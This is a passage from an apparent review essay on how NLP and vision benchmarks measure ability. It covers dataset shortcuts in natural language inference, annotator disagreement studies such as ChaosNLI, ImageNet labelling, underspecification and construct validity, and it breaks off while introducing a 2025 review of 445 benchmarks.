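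Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that shortcut, but it would also make every label equally likely for "not good", so nobody could learn from these examples that the phrase is unfavourable. Balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave no information about the labels in the dataset. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing removes all the spurious correlations and keeps enough information to learn from. They accept that balancing can remove some of these correlations and improve generalisation.

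Schwartz and Stanovsky describe later datasets whose builders used models to filter out easy examples, only for stronger models to soon solve what was left. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the likely continuation of a text, accuracy rose from 47% at its release to 93% within about two years. They take this as a sign that larger models find subtler clues, although larger models may also simply understand more.

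A dataset can contain few clues and still be a poor measure of inference. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reported that hypothesis-only models did poorly on its dataset. But in two of its three rounds of data collection, a leading model given both sentences did hardly better than one given only the hypothesis. Low hypothesis-only accuracy showed that few clues remained, but the full model's score revealed little about its ability to draw inferences, except that it could not handle those examples.

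Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that removing every correlation would be undesirable. People leave most of what they mean unsaid, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would have no such defaults. The argument is persuasive for questions with little context, but less so for NLI, where the premise supplies the context. A model doing NLI doesn't need to assume that a hypothesis is false because the people in it are asleep.

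### A clue in the data and a model's use of it

A classifier trained only on hypotheses can show that a dataset contains clues, but not whether a model that also sees the context uses them. To test this, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose examples that a hypothesis-only model got right and rewrote the context by hand so that a different label became correct. A model trained on full examples often predicted the new label, even though the clue in the hypothesis still pointed to the old one.

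A larger follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), had a less favourable result. It found that models trained on full examples may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and data.

A simpler check is to delete the premise when testing a model that was trained on both sentences. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), this reduced accuracy on MNLI to 35.5% for BERT and 35.2% for RoBERTa, about the same as always giving the most common label, while an older network kept 45.2%. The paper presents this as a point in BERT and RoBERTa's favor, but it is weak evidence that they don't rely on clues in the remaining sentence, because their training included no empty premises. They might give a fixed answer when the premise is empty and still rely on clues when it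 is present.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) automated the search for clues and the test of whether models use them. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. A statistical test keeps the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another step rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls by more than a small threshold, Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern.

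Researchers found ten patterns in MNLI, including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on one of the strongest patterns, in which the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high with this pattern as without it. A model can therefore fail to use a strong clue in its training data, and two models trained on the same data can use different clues.

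The rewriting did not always preserve an example's label, which stayed the same in 94 of 100 rewritten examples checked. When an example contained several patterns, the procedure removed them together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each. On two sets of film reviews, the method found no reliance on favourable and unfavourable words. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion that the label records. But a rewrite that preserves the opinion may well replace one favourable word with another, and a model that only counts such words would still pass the test.

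The result for RoBERTa is compatible with that of Srikanth and Rudinger, who also tested it, because the two studies changed different things. A model can rely on a clue enough that removing it lowers the model's confidence, yet still change its answer when the premise clearly requires it. Most of these models probably rely on the clues to some degree, but not completely.

### Answering without the question

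Models sometimes succeed on partial input by using knowledge of the world. One dataset that Poliak and colleagues tested asks, among other things, whether a participant in an event was sentient. Without reading the premise, their network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected the same claim about a campaign. Poliak and colleagues distinguish using such regularities of the world from using annotation artifacts, though they still think that interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. They cite a stricter definition from Glickman and colleagues, on which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more probable, so a fact that is already certain cannot count as entailed.

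The same issue arises when large language models take multiple-choice tests. In 2024, Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave four models only the answer options from three datasets, without the questions. The models beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 33 percentage points. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain this, and the models could sometimes infer a plausible question from the options. In 2025, Balepur and colleagues also found attempts to reconstruct the missing question in the reasoning that some models write out. They argued that success without the question is not always a flaw.

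Suppose the question is hidden and the options are "whale", "salmon", "trout" and "cod". A sensible person would guess that the answer is the mammal and choose "whale". The guess draws on knowledge of both animals and how people write tests, since they often surround the right answer with wrong ones that resemble each other. If the question were which animal swims upstream to breed, the guess would be wrong.

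Inferring the question from the options is hard to call cheating when the researcher has withheld the question and still asked for an answer, because it is the best method available. It would be fair to call it cheating if a model received the question about swimming upstream and still chose "whale". Accuracy on the options alone cannot show whether a model would do that, just as a hypothesis-only score cannot show what a model does with the premise. It does show that part of a high score on the full test could come from the options, which matters if the test is meant to measure knowledge of the answers.

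## When annotators disagree about the right answer

An NLI model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the dataset's labels. Each label records the judgment of a few people, and other people would have judged some sentence pairs differently. When a model's answer differs from the label on one of those pairs, it may be a mistake, or it may be an answer that many careful readers would also give. To tell which, we need to know what the task is, and researchers were already arguing about that before SNLI and MNLI existed.

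### The dispute over what counts as an inference

In 2005 a European research network called PASCAL held the first public competition in recognising textual entailment, the older name for NLI. The organisers, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), defined the task informally in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*. They said that a premise entails a hypothesis if a person reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. They assumed the reader had an ordinary understanding of the language and common background knowledge.

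Formal semantics has a stricter definition, which requires the hypothesis to be true in every possible circumstance where the premise is true. The two definitions lead to different labels for one of the competition's examples. The premise mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. Dagan and colleagues concede that he could in theory have been wounded in 1993 and died in 1994, but they labelled the pair true because any ordinary reader would accept the inference.

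They also wrote that the task definition was "clearly not mature yet". The definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) was worded slightly differently and did not mention likelihood. The workshop's programme included a panel on refining the definition.

Two people judged each pair and agreed on about 80% of them. True and false pairs were equally common, so two people guessing at random would have agreed half the time. Kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.6, a moderate level. Dagan and colleagues discarded the 20% of pairs on which the judges differed, and one organiser removed another 13% that seemed controversial. Other teams later labelled parts of the remaining set and agreed with the official labels 91% to 96% of the time, partly because the organisers had deleted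 the pairs on which their definition gave no clear answer.

In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) asked for a more precise definition and disputed several of the competition's labels. The organisers had accepted that a hippo attacks a human because the premise said hippos quite often come into conflict with people, although a conflict need not be an attack. They had also labelled a pair true when the inference holds only if the reader knows that BSE stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy. Yet they had labelled a third pair false, apparently because a reader was not supposed to know that "Teen Spirit" is short for the Nirvana song "Smells Like Teen Spirit". It is hard to think of a rule about background knowledge that would justify both of the last two labels.

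Zaenen and colleagues proposed sorting inferences by how a writer becomes committed to them. "Bill murdered John" entails that Bill killed John because of what the words mean. "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits the writer to the claim that Bush was right, although the sentence does not assert it. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, but the writer can take this back in the next sentence. Zaenen and colleagues wanted the organisers to add pairs that tested each kind of inference, even if that meant making up sentences, and to state which general knowledge a system may use.

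According to *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that researchers should not prescribe which inferences are allowed. He thought the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and that language systems should model the inferences people draw in practice, including those an author could take back. He had in mind readers who were "awake, careful, moderately intelligent and informed", but not specialists in meaning.

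Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe the choice as between a precise definition that may be impractical and a natural one that may be ill-defined. The field never formally settled it, but later datasets mostly followed Manning, who co-authored SNLI. The untrained workers on SNLI and MNLI received short instructions and otherwise used their own judgment.

They also kept one correct label per pair, which does not follow from Manning's position. If the right answer is whatever ordinary readers would infer, and readers are evenly split between two inferences, the definition does not give a single right answer.

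### Fifty readers for each pair

To find out how often this happens, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and showed each pair to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers answered on a slider from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false) to 50 (it is definitely true), where the middle meant that the premise did not determine which.

The researchers then removed all ratings by 14 workers whose answers correlated poorly with other people's, and by 37 who had given too few usable ratings. They also dropped pairs with fewer than 15 remaining ratings, which left 496 pairs with a mean of 39 ratings each. Some people use the ends of a slider more than others, so the researchers rescaled each worker's ratings in each batch of pairs to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

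If disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a pair should scatter around one true value in a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), with a wider curve for a harder pair. If people read the pair in two ways, the ratings should form two clusters. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings at random and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, and the second was a mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) in which the fitting procedure chose the number of curves, possibly just one. They then compared how probable the ten held-out ratings were under each model, because a mixture with extra curves could overfit the ratings used for fitting.

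Suppose half of the ratings lie around −1 and half around +1, each half with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best single normal curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.04. It gives a new rating of −1 a probability density of 0.24, while a mixture of two curves gives it 0.66, so the mixture predicts new ratings much better. The single curve is highest at 0, which would mean that the premise leaves the hypothesis open. Almost nobody chose that rating, but a model trained on the average would learn it as the right answer.

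The two models did equally well on most of the 496 pairs, because one curve was enough. Where they differed, the mixture nearly always predicted better. About 100 pairs (20%) had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and more than two substantial curves were rare. In one pair with a substantial second curve, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether something must have happened if a person "confesses that" it did.

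The 20% estimate could be too high, because the test assumes bell-shaped noise, and ratings on a slider can pile up at one end and tail off towards the middle. Two bell curves may fit that lopsided pattern better than one, even if everyone understood the pair in the same way. The estimate could also be too low, because the cutoff of 0.2 leaves out smaller minorities with a consistent reading of their own.

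Annotators don't seem to disagree only because they fill in missing context differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a related word. Raters judged either the two words alone, the two sentences, or the hypothesis against a whole paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose with context, from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The mixture's advantage in predicting held-out ratings (the difference in log-likelihood) was 0.11 for words, 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs.

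Without context, raters mostly agreed that one of "boating" and "picnicking" may or may not involve the other. When they read a paragraph about what people do on the water of a particular canal, one group moved towards contradiction and a smaller group stayed near neutral. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default readings of isolated words but are more likely to reason about what the author meant when they read a paragraph. They call the experiment exploratory because longer texts are also more tiring to judge. Fatigue could explain the higher variance but probably not the clusters, since random carelessness should spread the ratings out.

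### A stadium for forty thousand people

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses an MNLI pair that has two defensible answers. In the premise, someone complains that a place, possibly a stadium, is not large enough, and recalls that about forty thousand people once squeezed in. The hypothesis is "It doesn't hold many people." Three of the five annotators chose entailment and two chose contradiction.

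The annotators disagree about "many", which needs a standard of comparison. The speaker thinks the place is too small, and "squeezed" suggests that forty thousand people were more than it could comfortably take. By the speaker's standard, the hypothesis follows. But forty thousand people in one place is a huge crowd by almost any other standard, which makes the hypothesis false. Neither the two sentences nor the annotators' instructions specify which standard to use. A model that answers "contradiction" is marked wrong because of one vote.

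With so few voters, the outcome also depends on who happened to be asked. If 60% of all readers would choose entailment and 40% contradiction, most of a random group of five will choose contradiction 32% of the time. With an 80–20 split, this happens only 6% of the time. The label of a closely divided pair is therefore a poor guide even to what most people think.

### A hundred labels for each pair

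Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, measured how often votes among a few annotators had chosen the wrong label. They collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs, all with only three of the original five labels in agreement. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, also includes 1,532 examples of a related task in which people choose the more plausible explanation of a short story.

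Before starting, each worker had to label five easy pairs correctly, and 39.9% failed. About one in ten of the later pairs was a hidden check, and workers who got too many of these wrong were blocked. These checks make carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of the remaining disagreement, but they may also have removed some people who read sentences in unusual but defensible ways.

The new majority label differed from the old one in 25.0% of the SNLI pairs and 31.8% of the MNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The old label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral, so the old label was unrepresentative. In another pair, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person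 is "falling to safety". The new annotators split evenly, 50 for entailment and 50 for neutral, and collecting more votes would not produce a meaningful majority.

Nie and colleagues tested several language models on these pairs. They also had a second group of people give 100 more labels to each of 200 pairs from each dataset, so that they could score this group's majority label as if it were a model's answer. RoBERTa-large was the most accurate model on these pairs.

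| Source of the answers | SNLI, old labels | SNLI, new labels | MNLI, old labels | MNLI, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 44.7% | 53.7% | 45.1% | 46.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9% | 78.7% | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| Majority of the second group | 77.5% | 94.0% | 66.0% | 86.0% |

Measured against the old MNLI labels, the model scored 67.4%, about as well as a hundred people voting together. Anyone who treated that score as a failure of understanding would have to say the same of the people. Measured against the new labels, the people lead by more than 20 points. The old labels had made the model look worse than it should against a perfect score, but they had also hidden how often it disagreed with most readers.

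The comparison is rough because the second group labelled only a sample of the pairs. The pairs are also the most disputed in each dataset. The changed labels make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the full MNLI development set (about 10,000 pairs each). New annotators disagreed much less in a pilot study of 100 SNLI pairs whose five original labels had all agreed.

When Nie and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much people agreed, the models' accuracy ranged from about 90% in the group with the most agreement to about 50% in the group with the least. They question whether it is worth improving scores on the disputed pairs, since a model can do little there except guess the majority opinion.

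### Scoring a model against the spread of answers

Both groups of researchers recommend a different test, in which a model predicts how people's answers divide. A classifier already gives each label a probability, so one might hope it gives 50% to each of two answers when people are evenly split.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski checked this with BERT, trained separately on each of their five datasets. They converted the slider ratings to labels by dividing the scale into equal parts. They kept only the 289 pairs on which the original label, the new majority label and BERT's preferred label were the same, so that BERT wasn't penalized for choosing the wrong label. The mismatch between BERT's probabilities and people's answers, measured by cross-entropy, was 0.37, compared with 0.03 for answers drawn at random from BERT's probabilities. BERT's confidence depended more on the dataset than on the pair.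 On SNLI, BERT typically put nearly all its probability on one label, while on one of the older datasets it nearly always spread its probability over several.

Nie and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p is the distribution of people's labels, q the model's probabilities and m the average of the two, the distance is

JSD = √( ½ Σ p·log(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log(q/m) ),

which is 0 if p and q are identical and grows as they move apart. On the SNLI pairs, the best model was at a distance of 0.220 from the human labels. Giving every label the same probability produced 0.383, and the second group of people was at 0.061. On the MNLI pairs the best model scored 0.306, slightly worse than the 0.302 for equal probabilities, while the second group scored 0.070. The models with the highest accuracy were often not the closest to people, and larger versions were not consistently closer than smaller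 ones. All of them date from 2018 to 2020, so the figures say little about the much larger models in use now.

It would be odd to blame the models for this gap, because their training labels did not record how readers divided. Training pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies of the labels it is given. If a dataset records only the majority opinion of a large group, a pair that 60% of readers judge to be entailment is always labelled "entailment", and a model does best by giving that label a probability of 100%. Most SNLI training pairs were never put to a vote. Their only label is the one a worker was told to write a hypothesis for, so a model that learns these labels perfectly will predict what the worker was asked to write rather than how readers would divide.

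The training target seems to matter. Meissner and colleagues showed in 2021 that models trained on distributions of answers come closer to human judgments and also predict the single label better, according to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (Jayaweera and Dorr, 2025). But collecting such distributions is expensive, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski find it unsatisfying to need them, because people learn which sentences are open to dispute even though they rarely see many others respond to the same sentence.

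### Ambiguity, differing assumptions and error

A distribution of labels shows how annotators split but not why. Jiang and de Marneffe studied 450 ChaosNLI pairs from MNLI, along with 60 MNLI pairs that had no majority label. They found ten sources of disagreement and grouped them by whether they came from the sentences, the instructions or the annotators' habits.

The disagreement over the stadium pair comes from the sentences themselves, since "many" is open to interpretation. The same is true of a pair in which someone says that something is absurd and Sir James nods. Sir James probably thinks it absurd too, and 63 of 100 annotators chose entailment, but 35 chose neutral because a nod is not a statement.

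Annotators disagree on other pairs because the instructions are incomplete. One premise mentions Nur Jahan's father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister, and the hypothesis gives that office to her husband. The hypothesis is false if there was only one such minister, but undetermined if both men could have served at different times. Annotators had to choose an assumption, and they split 24–45–31 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. In some MNLI pairs, both sentences are questions. For "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 annotators chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction. Questions are neither true nor false, and no accepted definition separates neutral pairs of questions from contradictory ones, so these pairs have no correct label.

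Annotators' habits pose the most awkward problem for anyone who wants people to set the standard. In one example, the premise gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, so strictly the hypothesis does not follow, yet 97 of 100 annotators accepted it. Zaenen and colleagues would presumably call this a mistake, but by Manning's standard it is right because ordinary readers would infer it. Whether the near-unanimous label is correct therefore still depends on which side one takes in the dispute of 2005 and 2006.

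Annotators also tend to choose entailment when the two sentences share most of their words, the same shortcut that McCoy and colleagues found in models. In an example from Jayaweera and Dorr, sunlight turns a woman's auburn hair to gold in the premise, while in the hypothesis her hair becomes golden and then the sunlight hits it. The hypothesis reverses the order of events, but a hurried reader may miss this because the wording is so similar. Jayaweera and Dorr consider this habit more likely to be error than interpretation, and cite a 2024 study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues for the point that some disagreements clearly come from mistakes.

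Annotators disagree for a mixture of reasons, which is a problem for scoring models against the distribution of their labels. A model could earn a good score by predicting that 40% of people will call two questions contradictory, or how many readers will overlook a reversed order of events. Such predictions describe annotators accurately, but few people would want a test of language understanding to reward them. Jiang and de Marneffe add that some uses, such as checking a claim against a source, need a definite answer. They prefer a model that lists every label a reader could reasonably choose. In their experiments, this recovered more of the possible interpretations than adding a fourth label, "complicated", to the usual three.

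### The case for detecting ambiguity first

Jayaweera and Dorr want a system to look for ambiguity before it draws any inference. It would decide whether the premise or the hypothesis is ambiguous, identify the type of ambiguity, write out a separate version for each reading, and label each version. For example, the premise "John likes Mary" contradicts the hypothesis "John doesn't know Mary" if liking someone means liking an acquaintance, but the pair is neutral if Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from afar. Once the readings are written out, each version has one correct label, and a model that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake.

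They give priority to ambiguity because they think it comes from the text itself, whereas better instructions can fix gaps in the guidelines, and annotators' habits need checking before anyone treats them as meaningful. But ambiguity and gaps in the guidelines are not always easy to separate. In another of their examples, which they class as ambiguity, the premise is that an organisation hopes to bring on 25 or 35 more people when a new building opens, and the hypothesis is that it already has a waiting list. Readers who disagree about the waiting list may understand every word the same way and differ only over how probable a hypothesis must be before it counts as entailed, which an instruction could settle.

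The proposal is also mostly a plan. Jayaweera and Dorr found no dataset that marks ambiguity by type and no established way to separate ambiguity from other sources of disagreement. In 2025, for instance, Park and Kim tried to detect ambiguous pairs from the internal activity of large language models, but they trained their system on disagreements of every kind, so it detects disagreement in general rather than ambiguity. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models were worse than people at recognising ambiguity. Annotators also sometimes choose the same label for different reasons, so even agreement can be misleading.

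### What a disputed label excuses

The argument for blaming the task is strong when readers really disagree. The dataset's builders let ordinary readers determine the right answer, the readers gave two answers, and the builders recorded only one as correct. A model that gives the other answer has not failed at the task as the builders defined it. The builders made the mistake when they reduced the readers' judgments to one label as if the readers had agreed.

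Annotator disagreement explains only some model errors. Four fifths of the pairs in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study had no substantial second cluster of ratings, so a single label or rating summarised them reasonably well. In MNLI, the pairs whose majority label changed in ChaosNLI make up about 5% of the development set. If a model is marked wrong on 10% of that set, labels that a larger group would overturn can account for at most about half of its errors. Some other errors would also be excusable because annotators were evenly divided, even though the majority label did not change.

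An answer can still be wrong when annotators disagree about a pair. None of the 100 annotators thought that gliding with a parachute contradicts falling to safety, so a model that answers "contradiction" is wrong, even though the annotators split about evenly between the other two labels. Agreement with annotators also doesn't show that a model has interpreted the sentences properly. In one MNLI premise, something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, and the hypothesis is that these townsfolk think it sounds convincing. A model that only counts shared words will choose entailment, as 68 of 100 annotators did.

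For the same reason, the disagreement does little to defend a model that ignores the premise. If the hypothesis is again "It doesn't hold many people" but the premise is about a rowing boat with two seats, nearly everyone would say that the hypothesis follows. If the premise instead says that the place holds more people than any other in the world, nearly everyone would call the hypothesis false. A model that looks only at the hypothesis has to give the same answer, or the same probabilities, for the boat, the record-holder and the stadium. It must therefore be wrong about the boat or the record-holder, regardless of how many people count as "many" for a stadium.

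## Whether a capability is defined before a benchmark measures it

Annotators disagreed about the stadium partly because nobody had told them how many people count as "many". One can argue that whole abilities are poorly defined in the same way. The terms "object recognition" and "language understanding" don't determine the right answer for a photograph of two objects or a sentence with two readings, even though they sound like abilities a model either has or lacks. On this view, a model can fail only on a particular dataset under a particular metric (the rule that turns its answers into a score), not at object recognition as such. A model that scores well by using a shortcut has therefore done the task as far as anyone defined it.

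In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) draw on Schlangen to explain that a task can be defined by a description, such as "name the object in the photograph", or by a dataset of inputs with their correct outputs. A model that gets every label in the dataset right can still fail at the task if the description defines it, but not if the dataset does. Raji and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers tend to rely on the dataset.

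### How ImageNet's pictures got their labels

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, described how ImageNet, the best-known object recognition dataset, was built. Its builders chose classes from WordNet, a database of English words organized by meaning, then entered each class into several search engines and used the search term as the proposed label for the resulting images. Workers on Mechanical Turk viewed a grid of candidate images for one class and selected those that contained it, regardless of what else was in the image. They did not know the other classes, and nobody asked them what an image mainly showed.

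A photograph of a man holding a tench has the label "tench" because it turned up in a search for that fish and enough workers agreed that it contained one. Anglers like to pose with tench, so many training pictures include hands. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) altered pictures to make a classifier label them as tench, and human fingers or faces appeared in some of the results. It used the same method to find that the classifier associated white sharks with the bars of a cage.

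The list of labels determines whether the fish or the person counts as the object, and also whether fingers are a useful clue. Among ImageNet's thousand classes, fingers help to separate a tench from a shark. But if a fishery wanted to sort anglers' photographs into tench, carp and bream, and anglers held all three in the same way, fingers would not help a model tell them apart.

Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from more than one of its classes. To measure how many, Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 pictures, ten from each class, and asked new workers to choose a label for each distinct object and to mark the main one. In 2,156 pictures, the workers found objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of those, most workers chose a main object that didn't match the ImageNet label. Models were about 10% less accurate on pictures with several objects, but the gap almost disappeared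 when Tsipras and colleagues rescored the same answers, accepting the label of any object in the picture.

On the 650 pictures, models still gave ImageNet's label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, models name the helmet, while people tend to name the military uniform below it, which is also an ImageNet class. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models have learned that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", but that these helmets are not common in pictures labelled "military uniform". That would be skill at guessing which search found the picture, and a metric that accepts only ImageNet's label rewards it.

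The claim about vagueness is partly correct, because the term "object recognition" leaves open whether the helmet or the uniform is the right answer. But the claim goes too far, because the term is clear for some pictures. *Learning Visual Explanations for DCNN-Based Image Classifiers Using an Attention Mechanism* (2022) describes a classifier that recognised sunglasses on a face but failed when no face was visible. We don't need a dataset to know that sunglasses on a table are still sunglasses.

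### Models that meet the same requirement and behave differently

A fixed dataset and metric do not fully determine how a model will behave. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a pipeline (the whole procedure that produces and checks a model) underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out accuracy. Those models may behave very differently on other data, and the builders cannot tell from the held-out score which one they have.

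One of their illustrations is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease at the start, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of

β − 1/D,

so the early case counts reveal only this difference. It is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also 0.2 if β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two forecasts start out the same, but at the peak the first has 30% of the population infected at once and the second less than 5%. Fitting the early counts more carefully cannot decide between them. The forecaster needs other information, such as how long patients remain infectious.

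D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with structural failures, which come from informative shortcuts such as the grass behind the blurry cows. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things the photograph does not show. In an underspecified pipeline, the shortcut is redundant, but the pipeline may still return a model that relies on it.

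To look for underspecification in practice, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They stress-tested the copies on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial corruptions and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

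| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. But accuracy fell from 76% to about 20% across the copies, and the differences between them were small compared with that drop, so an unlucky seed explains little of the failure. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing only the seed explores a small part of the range of models a pipeline could return, and BiT's better results show that much depends on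 the rest of the pipeline.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested models for gender stereotypes. They trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then checked whether each of the 100 models rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They did this for many occupations and compared the difference in ratings with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States.

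All the models did about equally well at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's, but the correlation between their gender associations and the employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the same correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate models did not rely much more on gender in either task (rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.08).

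A model at 0.7 did not need the stereotype to reach its accuracy, since a model at 0.3 was about as accurate. Yet it is odd to blame the first model, which met the only requirement anyone had checked and differed from the others by a random number. D'Amour and colleagues blame the pipeline, because it selects only for held-out accuracy and chooses arbitrarily among equally accurate models. That seems right, but a pipeline can select only for requirements that someone has stated. Builders who wanted a model that ignores gender had left that requirement out, and stating it might not have reduced accuracy. In a preliminary test on hospital records, D'Amour and colleagues removed the time stamps from a model that predicts kidney injury, and it predicted as well as before.

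If the builders had required 50% accuracy on the pixelated pictures, however, no ResNet-50 copy would have come close. The requirement would have revealed a failure of the whole pipeline instead of helping them choose among its models.

### Whether a finite dataset can stand for a general ability

Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark for "general" vision or language cannot cover everything it claims to, because any dataset is finite and comes from a particular place and time. They compare such benchmarks to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave their paper its title. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the world, but when Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors.

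Raji and colleagues' evidence is mostly about how builders choose what goes into a benchmark. The creators of GLUE, a benchmark for general language understanding, started from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some because of licensing or awkward formats. Half of the GLUE tasks that Raji and colleagues list are forms of inference. About 45% of the pictures in one version of ImageNet came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. If its builders had searched in Hindi, they would have found different pictures even for "wedding" and "spice".

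Being finite doesn't by itself stop a benchmark from representing a broader capability, since the same argument would rule out opinion polls. A poll of a thousand well-chosen people can tell us a good deal about a country because someone has defined the population and drawn people from it in a known way. Nobody had defined the population of language tasks from which GLUE was a sample, so there is no comparable reason to think its score represents performance on the rest. This objection is stronger than the one about finiteness, and it would apply to a benchmark of any size.

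Raji and colleagues recommend that benchmarks cover specific tasks with a stated context, as early speech recognition benchmarks did, and that researchers study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analyses. Their criticism also counts against the idea that a dataset defines the ability it tests. They complain that GLUE neglects negation and the way context affects meaning, and identifying such gaps requires some prior idea of what language understanding includes.

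### A problem that psychologists met first

An employer who wants to predict job performance can check a test against how people later do the job, but psychologists have no such standard for anxiety. In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" for such cases, and Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). A construct is an assumed attribute of people, such as anxiety, that their test results are supposed to reflect. Researchers need construct validation whenever they accept no single outcome, and no defined set of test questions, as a full definition of the attribute.

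In Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. If a questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety, high scorers should sweat more when told they have failed an exam, and their friends should rate them as tense. Their scores should have little to do with social class, since a strong link might mean that the questionnaire measures academic ambition. If one of these predictions fails, Cronbach and Meehl give three possible explanations: the test does not measure the construct, the theory about the construct is wrong, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction.

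The history of temperature shows how a measure can improve on the idea it started from. People first judged heat by touch, and they trusted a column of mercury only because it roughly matched what they felt. But observers agreed more about the mercury than about their sensations, and melting points turned out to be nearly constant on its scale. Physicists later explained the connection through the motion of molecules. Today, if a thermometer reading differs from what we feel, we trust the thermometer.

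### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

In *Measuring what Matters* (November 2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword, with a language model and by hand, and kept 445 that introduced a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each.

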